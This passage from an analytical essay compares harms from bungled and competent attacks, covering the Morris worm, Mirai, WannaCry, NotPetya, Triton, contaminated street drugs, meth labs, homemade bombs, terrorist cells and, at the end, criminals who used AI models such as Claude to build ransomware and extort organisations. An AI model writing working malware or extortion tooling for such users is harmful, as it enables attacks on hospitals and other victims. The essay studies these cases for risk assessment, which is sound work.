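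Nobody counted the infected machines. The familiar figure of 6,000 reportedly came from someone estimating that the worm had infected 10 percent of the computers at MIT and applying that rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer, and put total losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end is too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own losses at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore estimated its at $100,000. These losses were mainly staff time, and the worm destroyed no files.

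If the worm had worked as Morris planned, it would have spread quietly and done almost nothing else. Administrators would probably have found it eventually and spent time removing it, but they would not have faced thousands of failing computers at once, so most of the harm was extra harm. Experts told GAO that, with a few changes, the worm could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. But a worm that did this would have been more malicious than the one Morris wanted, rather than a more competent version of it.

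Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that the statute required proof that he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage that followed. An intruder can therefore be convicted even if he caused the damage by mistake. Someone who accesses another person's computer by accident commits no crime under that provision. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

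### The attack on Deutsche Telekom's customers

According to CNN's *Hacker who took down entire nation's internet is jailed* (2019), a senior employee of the Liberian phone company Cellcom hired Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, to attack its rival Lonestar, though nothing suggests that Cellcom itself knew. Kaye wanted to do serious damage to Lonestar, but not to anyone in Germany. He used a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker can order to flood a victim with traffic. In November 2016, he tried to add large numbers of home routers to it.

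About 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers then had connection problems, and some lost service completely. Deutsche Telekom says in *13 answers to attack on routers* that the malware infected none of their routers. Its later statement, *Router attack*, explains that some models crashed under the mass of incoming requests. Early press accounts differ. DW reported in *Global internet attack* (2016) that the company's own defences had knocked the routers offline, and Walsh wrote in *Briton sorry he hacked a million routers* (2017) that customers removed the malware by resetting them. Deutsche Telekom had an obvious reason to deny an infection, but the Shadowserver Foundation, which helped the German police, also describes a failed attempt at mass infection in *Mirai Botnet #14*. Manske, an investigator quoted by Fordham University, agrees that Kaye caused the outage inadvertently.

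According to NPR's *British hacker known as Spiderman sentenced over cyberattack* (2017), Kaye told the court in Cologne that his client had never asked him to attack Deutsche Telekom. The company put the damage at about €2 million, or $2.3 million. That is a little over €2 per affected customer and presumably excludes customers' own losses from the outage. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the attack also affected a water treatment facility in Cologne, but did not describe any consequences there.

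Kaye also had a botnet that worked, which makes it easier than usual to estimate what a working version would have done. Lonestar spent about $600,000 defending itself and estimated that its revenue fell from $84 million to $17 million between October 2016 and February 2017. Kaye's lawyer told the London court that no evidence supported the company's figures. But even if Lonestar exaggerated the fall tenfold, it lost $6.7 million, nearly three times the damage that Deutsche Telekom reported. Several hundred thousand extra routers would have made the attacks on Lonestar stronger.

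A Deutsche Telekom spokesperson called the attack "badly programmed" and said the consequences would otherwise have been "a lot worse". German officials warned that the finished botnet could have overwhelmed the internet worldwide. Nobody can check that prediction, but the spokesperson's more modest claim fits what happened to Lonestar.

Kaye's working attacks also hurt bystanders. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Kaye admitted inadvertently knocking out internet access for much of Liberia, although his lawyer maintained that Lonestar's customers had at worst suffered slow connections. If the admission is accurate, Kaye may have done more collateral harm with his working botnet than with his failed attempt to enlarge it. Collateral harm alone is therefore poor evidence of incompetence, because a powerful attack can also do more damage than intended.

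The failure in Germany probably also spared people in Liberia further attacks. German police opened their investigation after the outage, and British police arrested Kaye in February 2017, the last month of the attacks on Lonestar. He might have continued for longer if the routers had joined the botnet without an outage. The Cologne court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and eight months for attempted computer sabotage, and a London court later sentenced him to two years and eight months in prison for the attacks on Lonestar.

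Kaye's lawyer in Cologne called his work "amateurish", while Britain's National Crime Agency called him "highly skilled", and each had a reason to say so. Kaye certainly had help, because he started from Mirai, malware whose creator had put its source code online. "The first one uses skill, everyone else uses software," the security expert Bruce Schneier said of such releases at a conference that week.

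### WannaCry and the accidental off switch

On May 12, 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading by itself between computers. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in *Investigation* (2017) that it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The US and British governments blamed North Korea that December, in statements cited in Pikkat's *WannaCry (2017)*. The ransomware's creators presumably wanted money but collected only about $140,000, according to Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*.

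WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and similar services in England's National Health Service, although the health service was not a specific target. It locked staff at 34 of these trusts out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some had shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care.

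Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, checked hospital records for the week of the attack. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients per day, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. The health department's estimate, which also covered primary care, was £19 million in lost output and more than £73 million in computer support and repairs. No health service organisation is known to have paid the ransom, so the attackers apparently earned nothing from this harm.

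It is harder to tell whether WannaCry caused any deaths. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but they call this a crude measure and note that at least 139 of the cancelled appointments were for people with suspected cancer. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. This is weak evidence that the attack caused deaths, because the index covers a whole year and the disruption lasted only a week. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised their mortality.

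The attack could easily have lasted longer. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who writes as MalwareTech, describes returning from lunch during a week off and noticing that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, as he often did to track infections. From then on, copies that could reach it shut down without locking any files. Hutchins didn't know this at first, and a colleague told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption.

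Whether WannaCry locked a trust's systems depended heavily on when it reached them. Of the 34 trusts it locked, 29 were in two regions that the health service believes were hit early in the day, before Hutchins registered the address. Officials later found 21 more trusts whose systems had contacted the address without being locked. Some of these contacts may have been security checks, but the others were probably infections that the switch had made harmless.

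Nobody outside the group that made WannaCry knows why the switch was there. Hutchins thinks it was a badly designed attempt to detect researchers' test systems. Jake Williams, a malware analyst whom Threatpost interviewed, thinks it was an off switch in an unfinished program that escaped from a test. He also cites the payment system, which gave the attackers no good way to tell which victims had paid. Williams is "100 percent sure" that the attackers never meant to release this version, but the evidence doesn't justify that much certainty. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) finds neither explanation satisfactory and offers no other.

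Whether the error increased or reduced the damage depends on which explanation is correct. If Williams is right, more careful authors would have released nothing that day, and their mistake caused all of the damage. If they meant to release the program, their mistake cut the attack short. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that lost hospital activity would have reached £35 million, about six times the actual figure, if WannaCry had infected every trust to the same extent. Neither explanation shows what a finished version would have done later. In ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, Jonathan Knudsen of the security company Synopsys says a better design could have made the result "much, much worse". That seems likely under either explanation, so WannaCry is weak evidence that competent attackers do less harm.

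### Broken ransomware or a weapon in disguise?

In June 2017, NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not get victims their files back. This resembles the lost encryption secrets of VECT or Nitrogen, but many analysts decided within days that NotPetya's makers had wanted to destroy data and had used the ransom demand as a disguise. In February 2018, the British and US governments attributed the attack to the Russian military, and the White House described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. The US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. Russia has denied responsibility.

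If the governments are right, NotPetya's makers meant to destroy files, and counting the attack as bungled ransomware would badly distort any estimate of M, the average harm of a harmful failure. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed an estimate of $10 billion in total damage. Suppose a researcher has ten genuine cases of bungled ransomware that did $1 million of damage each. Adding NotPetya would raise the average to about $910 million.

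Technical evidence often fails to settle what a malware author intended, because the same clue can support different conclusions. NotPetya's makers gave victims a single contact email address, which its provider soon closed, and analysts took such carelessness about payment as a sign that money was not the aim. WannaCry's payment system was also carelessly made, but Williams took this as a sign of unfinished work.

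What the authors stood to gain, or did afterwards, is usually better evidence of intent. VECT's makers were recruiting affiliates who needed a working decryptor, so they had little to gain from destroying files. Morris tried to tell people how to stop his worm, which is hard to explain if he wanted the crashes. Kaye's paying client was in Liberia, so he had no reason to disconnect Germans. For NotPetya, the main evidence is its attribution to a state in conflict with Ukraine, and part of the intelligence behind that attribution remains secret.

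Attackers may also intend some effects of an attack and not others. NotPetya's makers could have meant to destroy data in Ukraine without meaning to stop container ships or drug production elsewhere. Its worldwide reach would then be a mistake, or at least a risk they ignored. To record this, an incident database would need separate fields for whether the attackers intended the kind of damage, the victims and the scale, instead of one field for intent.

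### Triton and the plant that shut itself down

Triton shows how an attacker's error can prevent a disaster. In 2017, intruders installed this malware at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, on the safety controllers, which are separate computers that stop the plant when conditions become dangerous. FireEye, a security company that investigated, reported in December that some of the controllers had detected a fault and automatically shut down the process. The plant's owner then looked for the cause and found the intrusion. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had been developing a way to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident.

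The owner lost production, and an emergency stop carries some risk, but there were no reports of injuries. A working version of the malware could have left the plant running without protection, perhaps until the attackers chose to cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. They may never have intended to go that far, but even a small chance of such a disaster would probably outweigh the harm from the shutdown.

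The plant was also lucky that the intruders made an error its controllers could detect, because the controllers were built to stop the process safely when they found a fault. A different mistake might have disabled the protection without anyone noticing. The intrusion was not discovered immediately. US prosecutors later described two emergency shutdowns, and Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, has said that people at the plant thought the first was an ordinary equipment failure.

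### When errors widen the harm

Automatic spread magnifies small errors because each copy makes more copies. Suppose an author expects the number of copies to grow by 10 percent an hour, which would turn one copy into about 10 after a day. If the true rate is 50 percent, there would be about 17,000. An attacker who breaks into companies one at a time can make an equally bad estimate with far less effect, and can stop after the first surprise.

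Errors that keep malware from spreading are much less visible. If the number of copies shrinks by 10 percent an hour, the program will probably die out within a day or two, and few people will ever hear of it. Famous worms are therefore a biased sample of badly made ones. They are evidence of how much damage a runaway program can do, but not of how often an incompetent author produces one.

An error in malware can reach more computers when they share technology. By one researcher's estimate, about three quarters of the computers on the Internet at the time of the Morris worm used some version of the same operating system. All the health service organisations that WannaCry infected had the same vulnerability, and before the attack none of the 88 trusts that officials had inspected passed a security assessment. But shared technology can also speed up repairs. Deutsche Telekom could send updates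 to its customers' routers, and every copy of that version of WannaCry contained the same kill switch. In 1988, no central body could do anything similar, and one computer maker told GAO that it had to prepare about 12 different patches for a single repair.

The harm also depends on whether anyone can stop the program after its release. Morris could only try to do so by asking strangers for help over the network that his worm had blocked. WannaCry stopped early only because an outsider found a kill switch that its creators may not have intended as one. Triton, by contrast, was confined to one plant, where an emergency system could limit the consequences.

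Malware without built-in limits is especially dangerous when its author has borrowed the powerful parts. Kaye started with someone else's botnet code, and WannaCry spread using a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Borrowed code can work correctly and still leave its user unable to predict or contain the result. In this way, it resembles partial assistance that gives someone the means to start something but not to stop it.

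Malware can cause wide harm and still do less damage than a working version would have done. Morris's worm, the attack on routers and WannaCry all spread automatically, but only the worm was clearly worse than what its author intended. Morris wanted to do very little damage, so almost any accident would have been worse than success. Kaye wanted to cripple a phone company and WannaCry's authors presumably wanted ransoms from as many people as possible, so their errors could prevent much more harm. In the formula, M/W is largest for people with fairly harmless goals and dangerous tools. Someone planning a prank or a demonstration might do less damage with competent help, but the same help would make a determined attacker more dangerous, and a helper who sees only the request may be unable to tell them apart.

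## Amateur drug-making, bomb-making and the people hurt by accidents

Errors in chemistry can blind, paralyse or kill, while errors in malware mostly lose people files, time and money. Those injured by chemistry errors may be customers, nearby children or police officers who respond. US health agencies recorded injuries from home-made drugs and bombs for years, so we can see roughly who gets hurt and whether obstructing the makers helps.

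### Customers who could not tell what they had bought

In the summer of 1982, several people in northern California became almost unable to move after injecting a "new heroin". Langston's *Chronic Parkinsonism in humans due to a product of meperidine-analog synthesis* (1983) describes four of them, a woman and three men aged 26 to 42, who all fell ill within a week of first taking the drug. Three were nearly immobile when they went to hospital, with a fixed stare and no intelligible speech. The fourth could still walk with a slow shuffle. They had parkinsonism, the stiffness, slowness and tremor of Parkinson's disease, which usually affects much older people. Medication helped, but none had recovered after five months, and one man who stopped taking it for five days could move only his eyes.

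The makers had apparently been trying to produce a synthetic opioid that acts like heroin. The drug they sold contained MPTP, a contaminant that destroys nerve cells in a part of the brain that controls movement. CDC's *Street-Drug Contaminant causing Parkinsonism*, a notice to American doctors, reports sporadic outbreaks over eight years in California, Maryland and Vancouver, with two deaths in Vancouver. Known cases were few, but doctors had mistaken some for catatonic schizophrenia, and CDC thought that more people had probably taken the drug and might fall ill years later. The damage was irreversible, though according to *Environmental Exposures and Parkinson's Disease*, patients' symptoms stayed stable instead of getting worse.

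A clean batch would also have done harm, because the intended drug was a potent opioid. But Langston's patients had all used heroin before, so the clean drug would mostly have replaced one opioid with another, and nobody would have developed parkinsonism from the contaminant, MPTP. Nearly all of their disability was therefore extra harm, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a failed project hurting its victims more than a successful one would have.

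The buyers had no way to protect themselves. Two of the patients, brothers, got their drug in Watsonville about three weeks before the other two got theirs in San Jose, so people were still buying it after the brothers had become ill. The brothers' supplier later handed over samples that still contained MPTP, though someone had reportedly added "good heroin" to make them more salable. The sellers seem to have dealt with the fault that customers could notice without removing the MPTP that crippled them, much as the ransomware gangs repaired the errors that were costing them money.

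Experience did not guarantee safety either. Langston also discusses a graduate student who made and injected the same opioid for months without trouble, until a later batch gave him parkinsonism. He died of an overdose two years after falling ill. In the formula, a project either works or fails, but someone who makes a drug repeatedly can do irreversible damage with one bad batch after many successful ones.

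Krokodil, a home-made opioid used mainly in Russia and Ukraine, is a less clear case. *Internet Search and Krokodil in the Russian Federation* attributes its typical injuries, including damaged blood vessels, infections and gangrene, to impurities. Some people also burn themselves while making it. *Meth Mouth* summarises a study of users whose jawbone had died. The condition came back after treatment in nearly a quarter of cases. But the pure drug isn't safe either. Chemists developed it in the 1930s as a substitute for morphine, and it turned out to be more addictive and shorter-lasting. Because the effects are short, users inject often, which raises their risk of HIV even if the drug is carefully made.

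Krokodil's spread also suggests that a shortage of one drug can push people towards a worse one. Pippari, Vallath and Hamid (2026), in *Multifocal Septic Manifestations of Chronic Krokodil Abuse*, cite estimates of up to a million Russian users by 2010 or 2011. They link the rise partly to a heroin shortage, and a later fall in reported cases to restrictions on a medicine that home producers relied on. That fall may not have lasted. *Surgical Treatment in Patients with Toxic Phosphorus Osteonecrosis* reports that jaw damage from home-made drugs, including krokodil, has become more common in Russia in recent years.

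Individual reports of krokodil injuries should be interpreted cautiously. Pippari and colleagues treated an American woman who had abscesses along her spine and infected clots in her lungs. She said she had injected krokodil, but she also injected heroin and cocaine, and the bacteria found in her blood often infect people who inject any drug. As of 2019, the US Drug Enforcement Administration had not identified a sample of krokodil since 2004.

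Alcohol has poisoned many more people at once. In September 2001, illegal spirits containing methanol, a poisonous alcohol, went on sale around Pärnu in western Estonia. The man who bottled them had reportedly bought the liquid from someone who said it was ordinary alcohol. He had no reason to want it to hurt anybody, unlike the US officials who had industrial alcohol poisoned during Prohibition. *Methanol poisoning and long term sequelae* (Paasma, Hovda and Jacobsen, 2009) counts 154 confirmed poisonings and 68 deaths, 43 of them outside hospital. Of the 86 survivors, 20 left hospital with lasting damage, mostly to their sight.

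Six years later, the researchers looked for the survivors. Twenty-six had died, 33 could not be traced, and 27 agreed to an examination. Of those 27, all five who had left hospital with damage still had it, and ten of the 22 who had seemed unharmed now had problems with their sight, their nervous system or both. Many had not seen an eye specialist in 2001, so doctors may have missed some of the damage then. Continued heavy drinking probably explains part of the rest.

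A competent bootlegger would have sold these people ordinary vodka, which was also dangerous for them. Alcohol intoxication killed seven of the 26 who died in the following years. But ordinary vodka would not have killed 68 people in one outbreak, so most of the harm was again extra harm.

Such outbreaks still happen. *The 2025 Brazilian methanol poisoning crisis* (Beltrami, Silva and Dexheimer, 2026) reports 24 confirmed cases and five deaths by October 8, 2025, with another 11 deaths under investigation. According to *Alcohol as poison*, researchers think methanol poisoning is increasing worldwide, but nobody has reliable figures.

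### Families, neighbours and police

A badly made drug hurts people who chose to take a drug but not the one they got, and making it can also hurt people who had no part in it. *Injuries from Methamphetamine-Related Chemical Incidents*, by Melnikova, Orr and colleagues, covers Louisiana, New York, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin from 2001 to 2012. State health departments had collected reports from police, the media and other sources about chemical releases, and the researchers selected those connected with making methamphetamine, including thefts of chemicals for that purpose.

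They found 1,325 incidents, and 87 of them (7 percent) injured a total of 162 people. Two adults died, a law enforcement official and a person who may have been making the drug. Ninety-seven of the injured were members of the public, including 26 children. Another 42 were law enforcement officials, 14 were employees of places such as motels and treatment centres, and seven were firefighters. Hospitals admitted 36 of the injured, including 19 children.

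The category "members of the public" includes the drug-makers themselves, so it is hard to leave their injuries out of the total. But 90 of the injured, or 56 percent, were children, officials, employees, firefighters or, in one case, another responder, and almost none of them can have been making the drug. The other 72 could have been makers, relatives or neighbours.

Police officers are at particular risk because they may not know what is inside a house. Only two of the injured law enforcement officials in the five states had worn protective equipment, whereas all seven injured firefighters had. In *North Carolina Toxic Substance Incidents Program 2010–2015*, Eiffert, Etienne and colleagues (2017) found that chemical releases of all kinds had injured 69 responders in the state. Methamphetamine production injured 20 of them, including 17 police officers.

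Illegal acts caused 124 of the releases recorded in North Carolina, and 29 percent of these injured someone, compared with 9 percent of all releases. The true difference is probably smaller, because the programme recorded releases in homes only if they led to an evacuation or some other public health measure, and so missed many minor ones.

Not all of these injuries count as extra harm. A laboratory can poison a child or a police officer while still producing the drug its owner wanted, and neither study records whether the drug-making succeeded. The figures therefore measure the overall danger of amateur production without isolating the part caused by incompetence. A better chemist would presumably have fewer fires and leaks, but might also run the laboratory for longer.

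Even the existence of a laboratory can be uncertain. After an explosion killed three people in Rotterdam, prosecutors accused a man of processing cocaine in a garage there, but a court acquitted him for lack of evidence (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Fatal Rotterdam explosion suspect acquitted for lack of evidence*). Anyone who had recorded the blast in a database as a drug-making accident would have relied on an accusation that prosecutors could not prove.

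### What happened after the restrictions of 2005

In 2005, many states restricted sales of the legal medicines used to make methamphetamine, and a federal law followed in 2006. Recorded incidents fell, then rose again from 2008 as makers found ways around the limits and a new, more dangerous production method became popular. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when restrictions stop some people and others carry on with worse methods.

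Melnikova and colleagues give totals for three periods of different lengths. Dividing by the number of years makes them easier to compare.

| | 2001–2004 | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year (approximate) | 167 | 73 | 87 |
| Share of incidents that injured someone | 4.8 percent | 5.0 percent | 10.1 percent |
| People injured per year | 14.3 | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| Children injured per year | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
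| People with burns per year | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Share of the injured treated at a hospital | 75 percent | 86 percent | 90 percent |

The number of incidents more than halved after the restrictions, but the number of people injured hardly changed. This may be partly chance. All 44 people injured between 2005 and 2007 were hurt in just 11 incidents, so one or two large accidents could have kept the number high.

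After 2008, an incident was twice as likely to injure someone as before, and the injuries were worse. Compared with the years before the restrictions, burns and hospital admissions both rose by about half, with admissions going from 2.8 to 4.2 a year. But slightly fewer people were injured overall, and far fewer of them were children. The restrictions at first reduced the number of harmful failures (m in the formula), but this reduction later disappeared. The average harm of each failure (M) may have ended up higher, depending on how one weighs a burned adult against a child who has inhaled fumes.

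The data show that some people kept going and hurt themselves and others more badly, but not that the restrictions increased the total number of injuries. People can cite the burns as evidence that obstruction backfires, or the data on children as evidence that it works.

Neither can be confident, because a new surveillance programme with a different method of counting replaced the old one in 2010, during the last period. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *National Toxic Substances Incidents Program*, warn that the data from the two are not comparable. The new programme left out home incidents that had not led to a public health measure. If these were mostly minor, the share of incidents with injuries would have risen even if laboratories had become no more dangerous. The number of incidents began to rise two years before the change, so the new rules cannot explain all of the increase,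 but the published table does not separate 2008 and 2009 from the later years.

Federal help with cleaning up seized laboratories stopped for a time in 2011. The Associated Press reported that local governments then left alone at least a third of the laboratories they knew about because they could not afford the cleanup. Fewer raids could reduce the number of recorded incidents and injured officers even if drug-making did not decline.

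There was also no comparison group of states without restrictions, and the drug's popularity was changing for other reasons. Evidence from individual states helps a little. Oregon went further than most in 2006 by requiring a prescription for the medicines, and afterwards reported fewer incidents and laboratory seizures. Mississippi did the same in 2010 and also seized fewer laboratories, but incidents increased in neighbouring Louisiana. Apparently, a strict rule can reduce production where it applies, but some makers or their suppliers move across the border.

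The restrictions resemble refusal more than flawed help, since no pharmacy gave anybody bad instructions. The makers learned the more dangerous method from each other. As described earlier, people who are refused can find poor help elsewhere, and these makers clearly did. But the records leave out the people who gave up after 2005 and the drug they would have made, so the study can show some of the harm obstruction caused but very little of its benefit.

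### What competent drug-makers would have added

If good instructions had prevented every injury recorded in the five states after 2008, they would have spared about 12 people a year, in a population of about 36 million. That benefit would have disappeared if the same instructions had increased the supply of methamphetamine enough to cause 12 more equally serious injuries a year among users. Even if the true number of accident victims was ten times higher, it would take only about 120 such injuries a year to cancel the benefit.

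Methamphetamine harms people even when nothing goes wrong in the laboratory. *Methamphetamine and Parkinson's Disease* describes a study of Californian hospital patients aged 50 and over, in which methamphetamine users had a 165 percent higher risk of developing Parkinson's disease than people treated for appendicitis. The same researchers found a similar link in a larger group they followed for up to 16 years. Users differ from appendicitis patients in many other ways, so the drug may not explain the whole difference in risk, but we can't assume that only contaminated batches damage the brain.

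Opioids show how much harm competent production can cause. Overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly illegally made fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 people in the United States in each of 2022 and 2023. Some of those deaths involved incompetence, because dealers mix the drug unevenly and buyers cannot judge the dose. But the chemistry usually works, which is why there is enough fentanyl to kill so many people. The known MPTP outbreaks, by contrast, were horrifying for those affected but stayed small.

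The argument for competent help is stronger if extra production would not lead to extra use. A home producer who makes methamphetamine only for himself, and would otherwise buy it from a dealer, adds little to total consumption by succeeding. Preventing his accident would then benefit his family and neighbours with almost no offsetting harm. Whether extra production increases use depends on drug markets, and injury records cannot show it. Harm-reduction services avoid this question by trying to make drug use safer without helping anyone produce more.

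### Homemade bombs

Most people who make small chemical bombs probably want a loud bang. *Homemade Chemical Bomb Incidents* (Strain, Welles and colleagues, 2013) reports 134 incidents in chemical-release records from 15 US states for 2003 to 2011, most commonly in schools, mailboxes and backyards. Nobody died, but 21 of the incidents injured a total of 53 people, including 35 youths and five police officers.

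One incident accounts for 16 of the 53 people hurt. A school janitor took a device away from students who were preparing it, and it went off. He, 12 students and three other staff members needed treatment, and about 1,640 people had to leave for five hours. In another case, a man picked up a device outside his home and it exploded in his hand. The researchers did not record what the makers intended. If the makers only wanted a prank, accidents like these did far more harm than a successful prank would have, much as the Morris worm did.

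The average number of incidents per state per year was six times higher than in an earlier study covering 1996 to early 2003. Strain and colleagues suggest that instructions on the internet may have contributed, which would be a case of volume uplift. Better detection is another possible reason. New York reported 67 incidents in nine years and Louisiana reported none, probably in large part because the states looked for them differently. Half of the reports came first from the media, which are more likely to cover an explosion if it hurts someone, so the share of incidents with injuries, 16 percent, is probably too high.

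Accidents also expose bomb-makers who might otherwise stay hidden. KIRO 7's *Explosion shakes Lakewood neighborhood after man experiments with homemade fireworks* (2026) reports on a man in Washington State who was seriously hurt in his backyard workshop, where investigators said he had been making explosive devices. John Nelson of St Helens, England, had no such accident. Police found about 400 bombs and booby traps in his home only after he died in June 2025, and then evacuated 200 households (Kersley, *The bombmaker next door*, 2026). Nobody knows how many similar collections exist, or therefore what share of amateur bomb-makers injure someone.

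In December 2024, an explosion in The Hague killed six people and brought down part of an apartment complex. Prosecutors say the main suspect wanted to destroy his former girlfriend's bridal shop on the ground floor, and they have asked for a life sentence (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Prosecutors demand life sentence for Tarwekamp mastermind*). He told the court that he had never intended to kill (DutchNews.nl, 2025, *"Unbelievably sorry" Tarwekamp explosion suspects in court*). If that is true, the deaths were collateral harm from an attack that reached its target. A lack of technical skill was hardly the main problem, since anyone could have warned him that people lived above the shop and might die.

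### When failure protects the intended victims

On the night of August 16, 2017, a house in the Spanish coastal town of Alcanar blew up. An Islamist cell had been preparing explosives there, and the blast killed two of its members, including the cleric who led it. It also hurt people outside the cell. According to Ara's *Two main accused of Ramblas terror attacks sentenced* (2021), a court later convicted two men of 29 counts of causing injury by gross negligence and ordered them to compensate 35 people, among them 13 police officers and two firefighters.

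The surviving members then drove vehicles into crowds in Barcelona and the nearby town of Cambrils, killing 16 people and injuring 140, according to ClickOrlando's *3 jailed over 2017 Barcelona attacks by Islamist extremists* (2021). The cell had originally intended to use vehicle bombs in Barcelona and possibly Paris, according to research published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. One suspect admitted to a larger plot within days, according to DW's *Barcelona attack suspect admits larger plot* (2017). The Local's *Spain hands long prison sentences to abettors* lists the Sagrada Familia basilica among the targets.

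Josep Lluis Trapero, a Catalan police official quoted in Aleteia's *Terrorist cell in Barcelona thought to have planned larger attack* (2017), said the explosion had stopped attacks "of an even bigger scope". An earlier attack supports his claim. In 1987, the Basque group ETA killed 21 people with one car bomb at a Barcelona shopping centre. Two bombs that deadly would have killed more than twice as many people as the cell did with vehicles and knives.

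This comparison also leaves out that the accident made the cell attack within a day, which removed any chance the police had of finding the bombs before they were ready. The bombs might not have worked anyway. On balance, the accident very probably saved lives. If the cell had been more careful, some of the 16 victims would presumably be alive, but other people would probably have died in their place.

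Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, failed more often and on a larger scale. It was wealthy and recruited science graduates, so it was not an amateur group in the usual sense. In the early 1990s, it released biological agents in and around Tokyo several times, but nobody is known to have died. It then turned increasingly to nerve gas. In June 1994, members used it in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case against the cult. The judges survived, but eight other people died. The cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people, including one who died of her injuries 25 years later, and injured thousands.

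A more competent group could have killed many more people in crowded trains, and effective biological weapons could have been worse still. Aum's failures therefore probably saved many lives, though its partial successes were terrible. The failures did not lead to the cult's early discovery, so it was free to try something else. Residents had complained about foul smells from its buildings since 1993, but police did not raid its main compound until two days after the subway attack.

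Groups like Aum are rare, but they matter a lot to any policy that covers everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 people want help with dangerous chemistry. Without good help, 999 of them would each have an accident that injures two people. The other person belongs to a group that would kill 5,000 people with good help and 20 without it. Competent help would then prevent 1,998 injuries and cause 4,980 more deaths. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of competent help, since most amateurs never injure anybody. If there were only a one in 100 chance that the 1,000 included someone from such a group, the expected number of additional deaths would fall to about 50, and preventing the accidents could easily matter more.

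## How flawed AI help to ill-meaning users is

Whether AI models make bungled projects more common depends on how often they give ill-meaning users usable help and how many of the errors in that help last long enough to hurt somebody.

### Did AI write the broken ransomware?

Computer Weekly suggested that Sicarii's developers might have introduced its missing-key error by relying too heavily on AI coding tools. Halcyon, which found the defect, was more cautious, with "moderate confidence" that the developers "may have used" AI tools, which "could have contributed" to the mistake. This is weak evidence that the developers used AI tools, and even weaker evidence that the tools contributed to the error.

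The evidence about VECT is weaker still. Check Point Research noticed that two versions of the program do not run in a list of former Soviet countries that includes Ukraine, which is odd because most ransomware gangs took Ukraine off such lists when the war with Russia began. Check Point Research suggests that an AI model may have written this country check from outdated training material, or that VECT's makers may have reused an old program. Neither theory explains the encryption defect.

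VECT's other faults could come from a careless model or an inexperienced person. It offers attackers a choice of encryption speeds but ignores their choice. It also splits its work into so many parallel tasks that it slows itself down, which Check Point Research blames on "developers who read about parallelism but skipped the part about profiling", meaning that they never measured the effect. That description would fit a chatbot's code as well as a person's. People misjudged their malware before AI could help write it, as Robert Morris did with his worm in 1988, so errors alone seldom reveal whether a person or a model made them.

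Even if investigators found a conversation in which an AI model wrote VECT's faulty encryption, they would still need to know what the gang would have done without the model's help. If the gang would have given up, a refusal would have spared every victim. If it would have copied a working program, the model made each attack worse but may have kept the number of attacks down. If it would have made the same mistake unaided, the model only saved it some time. Nothing published about Sicarii or VECT shows which of these is true.

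### Attackers who certainly or probably used AI

Evidence of AI use is much stronger when the company that runs the model has seen the conversations. Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had used Claude to develop several variants of ransomware and sold them on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic, this person appeared to depend on AI to produce "functional malware" and could not have built or repaired core parts such as the encryption without it.

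The word "functional" may not mean that victims could recover their data, though it suggests competent help. Someone who can't write encryption probably can't check it either, and a quick test on a few small files would not expose a defect like VECT's. The defect would show up when a buyer attacked a company and the company tried to restore a large database, which Anthropic would be unlikely to see.

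In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it, demanding ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal did not encrypt the data, so a coding error could not have made victims' files unrecoverable. Such permanent loss of files is one of the best-documented kinds of extra harm, and it should become less common as extortionists turn from encryption to threats of publication, whatever the quality of AI help.

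Some gangs seem to have used AI mainly to work faster. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) describes a gang that apparently developed its malware with AI and listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other ransomware gang that month. Many of the datasets it leaked were recycled from earlier campaigns, so the true number of victims may be much lower. The case is modest evidence that AI helps gangs attack more victims, but the number of victims a gang lists doesn't show whether its encryption works.

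Experienced criminals can keep a poor AI tool away from the part of an attack where its errors would matter. In early 2026, IBM's researchers investigated a ransomware attack and found a backdoor, a program that lets intruders keep sending commands to a computer they have broken into, that an AI model had probably written. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* names it Slopoly and calls it "mediocre at best". It is far less advanced than described in its code comments, but it worked, and the attackers kept access to a server for more than a week. They had several other backdoors and seem to have been trying this one out. They encrypted files with Interlock, a separate program for which they hold the secret key, so Slopoly's quality did not affect whether the victim could recover its data.

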